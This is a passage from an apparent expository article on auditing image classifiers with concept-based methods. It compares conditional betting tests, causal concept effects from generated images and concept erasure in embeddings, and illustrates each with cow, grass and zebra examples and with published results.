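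Conditioning on whether a cow is actually present removes the dependence between the classifier's output and grass. With or without grass, the classifier always outputs "cow" for photographs with cows and never does for the others. But c-SKIT conditions on concept scores, which can be wrong. For example, a cow score that is either "high" or "low" might be wrong in 10% of photographs, regardless of whether they contain grass.

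| Cow score | Grass | Photographs | Classifier says "cow" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | yes | 410 | 405 | 99% |
| high | no | 90 | 45 | 50% |
| low | yes | 90 | 45 | 50% |
| low | no | 410 | 5 | 1% |

Among photographs with a high cow score, the classifier labels 99% of those with grass and 50% of those without grass as "cow". A photograph with a high cow score and no grass is equally likely to show a cow on a beach or to have a wrong score. Grass therefore helps identify wrong cow scores, so it provides information about the output that the cow score does not.

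This rejection is correct, because the null hypothesis is about the scores and is false. An exact sampler doesn't prevent it, and more photographs make it more likely. In a game with a payoff of 1 when the real grass label fits the output better than a substitute does, and −1 when it fits worse, wealth reaches 20 after about 80 photographs. Even if the cow score is wrong only 1% of the time, there is still a gap between 99.9% and 92%.

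Real audits may do worse, because the rule that Teneggi and Sulam applied to Imagenette would exclude "cow" from the list of concepts for overlapping with the class name. The audit would have to use "horns" and "hooves" instead, which are weaker evidence of whether a cow is present.

A second classifier labels a photograph "cow" whenever it contains grass. It is right for 90% of the photographs, and SKIT rejects the null hypothesis for grass here too. Both rejections are correct, but only the second classifier will miss a cow on a beach. An auditor who knew only the test result might try to repair the first classifier, which works correctly.

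### Near-synonyms and other ways to miss a concept

Conditioning can also hide a concept that the classifier uses, as it might with "meat" and "meat teeth" for tigers. For example, suppose the list contains both "grass" and "meadow", each score has a correlation of 0.6 with the output, and all three quantities are jointly normal. Without conditioning, the best possible bettor, who knows the whole distribution, needs about 13 photographs to reach a wealth of 20. If the two concept scores have a correlation of 0.9, the same bettor needs about 200 photographs to detect grass given meadow. With a correlation of 0.98, the bettor needs about 1,050, more than the 800 that Teneggi and Sulam allowed c-SKIT. The same numbers apply to meadow given grass, so the auditor would probably find neither concept important, although a test without conditioning would have detected either one.

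One remedy is to remove near-synonyms beforehand. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) compared the text vectors of all pairs of words in their vocabulary and dropped the less frequent word whenever the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9. For c-SKIT, the correlation between two words' scores across the photographs is the better criterion, because words with dissimilar vectors can still have correlated scores.

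An auditor can also test grass and meadow as a group. The sampler then draws substitutes for both together, given the remaining scores, for instance by taking both from the same photograph in the bank. The same symmetry as before keeps the game fair. A rejection shows that the pair matters, but not which word is the better description.

A longer list of concepts captures more of what the classifier responds to, which helps with confusions like the one between cows and grass, but it also includes more near-synonyms and is harder to read. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied such lists with 125 participants. Participants recognized 72% of the concepts present in an image when they had 8 to check, but only 57% when they had 32.

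For all these reasons, failing to reject is not evidence that the classifier doesn't use a concept. The collection may also vary too little. If a farm supplies only photographs taken in its pastures, with and without cows, the grass score hardly changes between photographs. No test of dependence could then detect that the second classifier relies on grass, because it outputs "cow" for every photograph.

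The auditor can measure how strong a dependence must be for the test to detect it. They add a small multiple of the grass score to the classifier's output, rerun the test, and increase the multiple until the test usually rejects. If this takes a very large multiple, the original failure to reject is almost no evidence that the classifier doesn't use grass.

### Does the vector measure what its name says?

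So far, "grass" has referred to actual grass in the image. In a real audit, it refers to the inner product with a vector that may respond to something other than grass.

Ramaswamy and colleagues learned two vectors for each of 32 concepts in a scene-classification network, one from ADE20k (19,733 labelled images) and one from Pascal (10,103). Each vector detected its concept well within its own collection. On average, an image with the concept scored higher than one without it 92% of the time for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. Yet the two vectors for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (−0.02 for "rock").

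This is a serious problem for TCAV, which measures how the output changes along the vector, because two almost perpendicular directions can give quite different results. It is weaker evidence against the betting tests, because they use only the scores, which can be strongly correlated even if the vectors are perpendicular. A better check for these tests would be whether a vector learned from one collection still detects rocks in the other.

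Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections explain the result. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. The choice of collection also affected a simpler method, which fits the classifier's predictions with a weighted sum of concept labels. With ADE20k, the top concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard", whereas with Pascal they were "plaything" and "road". Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a collection that resembles the classifier's training data, which is sensible for the betting tests too.

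Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts are harder to detect than the classes they are supposed to explain. The median detection score, where 100% is perfect, was 7.6% for the concepts in a widely used collection and 37.5% for the scene classes. "Toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" were all harder to detect than "bathroom". They argue that a network can hardly infer "bathroom" from "bathtub" if it is worse at recognizing bathtubs than bathrooms.

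That argument isn't conclusive, because the test was whether a linear model could read the concept from the network's final features. A network might recognize bathtubs at an earlier stage and discard the information once it has classified the image as a bathroom. But the betting tests also take their concept scores from the final embedding, so if concepts are hard to detect there, the scores are noisy. As the cow example shows, conditioning on noisy scores leaves dependence that conditioning on the real concepts would remove. The median was only 2.3% for the bird attributes in CUB, for which Teneggi and Sulam used human annotations instead of scores.

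Text-derived vectors remove the need to choose pictures, but the underlying problem remains. Canizales and colleagues obtained a vector for each word by averaging CLIP's text embeddings of dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a …", and checked some of these vectors against detectors learned from labelled images. The learned detector for wheels gave photographs with wheels an average score of 0.92. Removing the text vector for "wheels" from the embeddings lowered the score only to 0.79. Removing "ears" instead, which should have made no difference, lowered it to 0.84. Most of the drop for "wheels" was therefore not specific to wheels, and the learned detector must respond largely to something the text vector misses. The check covers only a few concepts, and the learned detector could also be at fault.

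Some of their results are hard to explain if the vectors represent the concepts they're named after. One of their networks labels satellite images by land use. It still classified 99% of the analysed images of annual crops correctly when they removed every concept in the vocabulary except "plate". For another network, "modest" was enough in 96% of cases. Canizales and colleagues treat such irrelevant concepts as a sign that a model relies on spurious features. But a satellite image of a field doesn't show a plate, so the network can't be relying on one. The "plate" vector probably measures some other property of these images, perhaps flat, evenly coloured shapes. A betting test could reject the null hypothesis for "plate" on the same images, and its guarantee would hold even though the concept was misnamed.

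### Changing the picture

To find out whether a classifier uses grass, one can add or remove grass and see what happens. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal effect of a concept C on the output F as

E[F | do(C = 1)] − E[F | do(C = 0)]

where "do" means that someone sets the concept to present or absent and lets the rest of the picture come about as usual. Without the two "do"s, the formula is simply the difference in average output between images that happen to have the concept and images that don't. For the cow detector, this plain difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the causal effect of grass is 0.

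Goyal and colleagues built such a case with artificial images. Each image contains one bar, which the classifier labels as horizontal or vertical. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network nevertheless learned to ignore colour, and its prediction did not change when they recoloured a bar. The causal effect of colour was therefore 0, but its TCAV score was 1.0, the maximum.

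Nobody can change a concept so cleanly in real photographs, so they trained a generative model, a variational autoencoder, to produce images with or without it. They used the model to generate pairs of new images that differ only in the concept, and to generate versions of existing images with the concept switched. The table shows their results for the bars and for photographs of bathrooms and showers into which they had pasted an object. They knew the true effect in both cases. The second column gives, for each of the two classes, the share of images with the concept (red, or the pasted object).

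| Images | Share with the concept | True effect | Generated pairs | Switched images | Plain difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Estimates from the generated pairs were always close to the true effect, while the plain difference was always too high. Switching the concept in existing images gave only about half of the true effect when the concept and the class were almost inseparable. In another set of bars, it gave an estimate of 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39. These errors matter because an auditor explaining decisions about particular photographs would have to use this method.

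A causal effect measured this way shows that changing the concept changes the output, which no test of dependence can show. The measurement assumes that the change affects nothing else. Goyal and colleagues concede that their generative model can pick up the same correlations as the classifier and may, for example, add cars when it should add only bicycles. They suggest checking that the measured effect of the class itself is large, and that the effect of a made-up concept, which they assign to images at random, is close to zero. Their model passed both checks on coloured digits, but they point out that passing doesn't prove an estimate correct.

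The definition also requires that one can change a concept without changing the others, which is impossible if two concepts exclude each other. Because the effect is an average, it can be zero for a concept that the classifier uses. For example, the earlier classifier gives a high zebra score when stripes and grass are both present or both absent. Adding grass raises the score of striped animals and lowers that of unstriped ones. If both are equally common, the average effect of grass is zero, although c-SKIT would detect that the score depends on grass given stripes.

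Newer image editors produce more convincing pictures, but the results can be just as hard to interpret. Canizales and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove the sea and the freight from photographs of ships, and the driver and the parking area from photographs of cars. According to their analysis of the embeddings, removing these concepts should have changed the predicted class, but the classifiers still gave the original class for 96% of the edited photographs.

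When the researchers measured the concept scores of the edited pictures, they still detected the supposedly removed concepts. A ship on a white background, for example, had a positive score for "sea". They conclude that the encoder may infer the sea from its context. Alternatively, the "sea" vector may partly measure ships. In either case, a test that rejects for "sea" shows a dependence on something in the embedding that remains when the picture contains no water.

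### Erasing a concept from the embedding

Canizales and colleagues' main method changes the embedding instead of the picture. It looks for two kinds of explanation for an image. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is enough to keep the predicted class when all the others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the predicted class when all the others are kept. A set is minimal if none of its concepts is superfluous.

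Working with sets of concepts helps when the concepts overlap. For photographs of deer that CLIP classified correctly, keeping "hunting" alone was enough to preserve the prediction in 74% of cases, and keeping "wildlife" alone was enough in 64%. Changing the prediction often required erasing more than one concept. The most common contrastive set under the same erasure method contained "wildlife", "hunting", "rack" (antlers) and "forest", and it applied to 24% of the photographs. A test of one concept given the others might miss all four, because each adds little to the rest.

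One of their three erasure methods makes the smallest change to the embedding that sets the erased scores to zero and leaves the other scores as they were. If the list contains only one concept and the head is linear, the output falls by the concept score times the inner product of the class and concept vectors. For the toy photograph, erasing stripes lowers the zebra score from 0.91 by 0.80 × 0.864, to 0.22. Erasing grass leaves it at 0.91, because the zebra and grass vectors are at right angles. x-SKIT nevertheless found that grass matters for this photograph given its stripes, in a population with embeddings spread evenly over all directions. Both results are correct, because erasure measures how the head responds to an altered embedding, while x-SKIT tests how outputs vary among embeddings that occur in the population.

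The result of erasing a concept also depends on the list of concepts. If the auditor erases grass from the toy photograph but keeps the stripes score at 0.80, the zebra score falls to 0.86. Near-synonyms cause a bigger problem, because erasing one while keeping the other's score fixed can require a large change to the embedding. Suppose an embedding of length 1 has a score of 0.3 for both "grass" and "meadow", and the two concept vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Setting one score to zero without changing the other moves the embedding by 1.5 times its length. There may be no photograph with an embedding near the result, so the head's output there is weak evidence of how it treats real photographs. With a similarity of 0.9, the limit that Canizales and colleagues chose, the embedding must still move by 0.7 times its length.

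The choice of erasure method also makes a large difference. Among photographs of cars that one network had classified correctly, the most common contrastive set under the method just described contained six concepts and applied to 19%. With another method, which removes a concept so thoroughly that no linear classifier can detect it afterwards, erasing the single word "civic" was enough in 88% of cases.

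Canizales and colleagues call their explanations formal because they come with a proof, but the proof for abductive sets depends on an assumption. A set is sufficient only if the prediction stays the same whichever of the other concepts are present. Checking this for a set of 10 out of 300 concepts would mean testing 2²⁹⁰ combinations. They test only the one in which all the other concepts are erased, and assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. When they tested this assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, the prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of checks, depending on the network and the class. An abductive set is therefore best read as usually sufficient. They prove that contrastive sets don't need the assumption, so those are correct for the given erasure method. They give no false alarm rate for either kind of set.

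### What speaks for testing

The betting tests don't require editing pictures or embeddings. The head works only on embeddings of real photographs, even in Teneggi and Sulam's x-SKIT experiments on photographs, so an odd result can't come from a badly edited background or an embedding that no picture would produce. A sampler for twenty scores is also much easier to build than a generator that removes only grass.

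Like the methods that intervene, but unlike concept bottleneck models, the tests also examine the model in use. Goyal and colleagues need even less access to the classifier than Teneggi and Sulam, because they use only its outputs.

Sometimes the auditor wants to know about dependence itself. If a model gives systematically lower scores to scans from one group of patients, a hospital has reason to investigate, regardless of whether the model responds to a sign of group membership or to something that merely occurs with it. The cause matters when the hospital decides what to do.

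To find out whether a classifier uses a concept, an auditor can let a test pick a few concepts and then intervene on those. The cow example doesn't require editing any images, because the collection already contains 50 photographs of cows away from grass and 50 of meadows without cows. Someone who looks at these 100 photographs will see that the classifier is right about every one. With real classifiers, such photographs may be too rare, or the errors too subtle to judge by eye.

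The auditor can then combine the two approaches. For each photograph with grass, they toss a coin to decide whether the editor replaces the grass with sand or with different grass, then use SKIT to test whether the classifier's output depends on the toss. Nothing in the original photograph can influence the toss, so if the output depends on it, the edit is the cause. The false alarm rate stays at or below α without any assumption about how grass scores are distributed. Replacing grass with grass in the control group also ensures that traces of editing don't count as an effect. The auditor must still assume that the two edits differ only in the grass. If the editor also removes the cow's hooves when it paints sand, the test will correctly detect an effect, but the auditor will wrongly attribute it to the grass.
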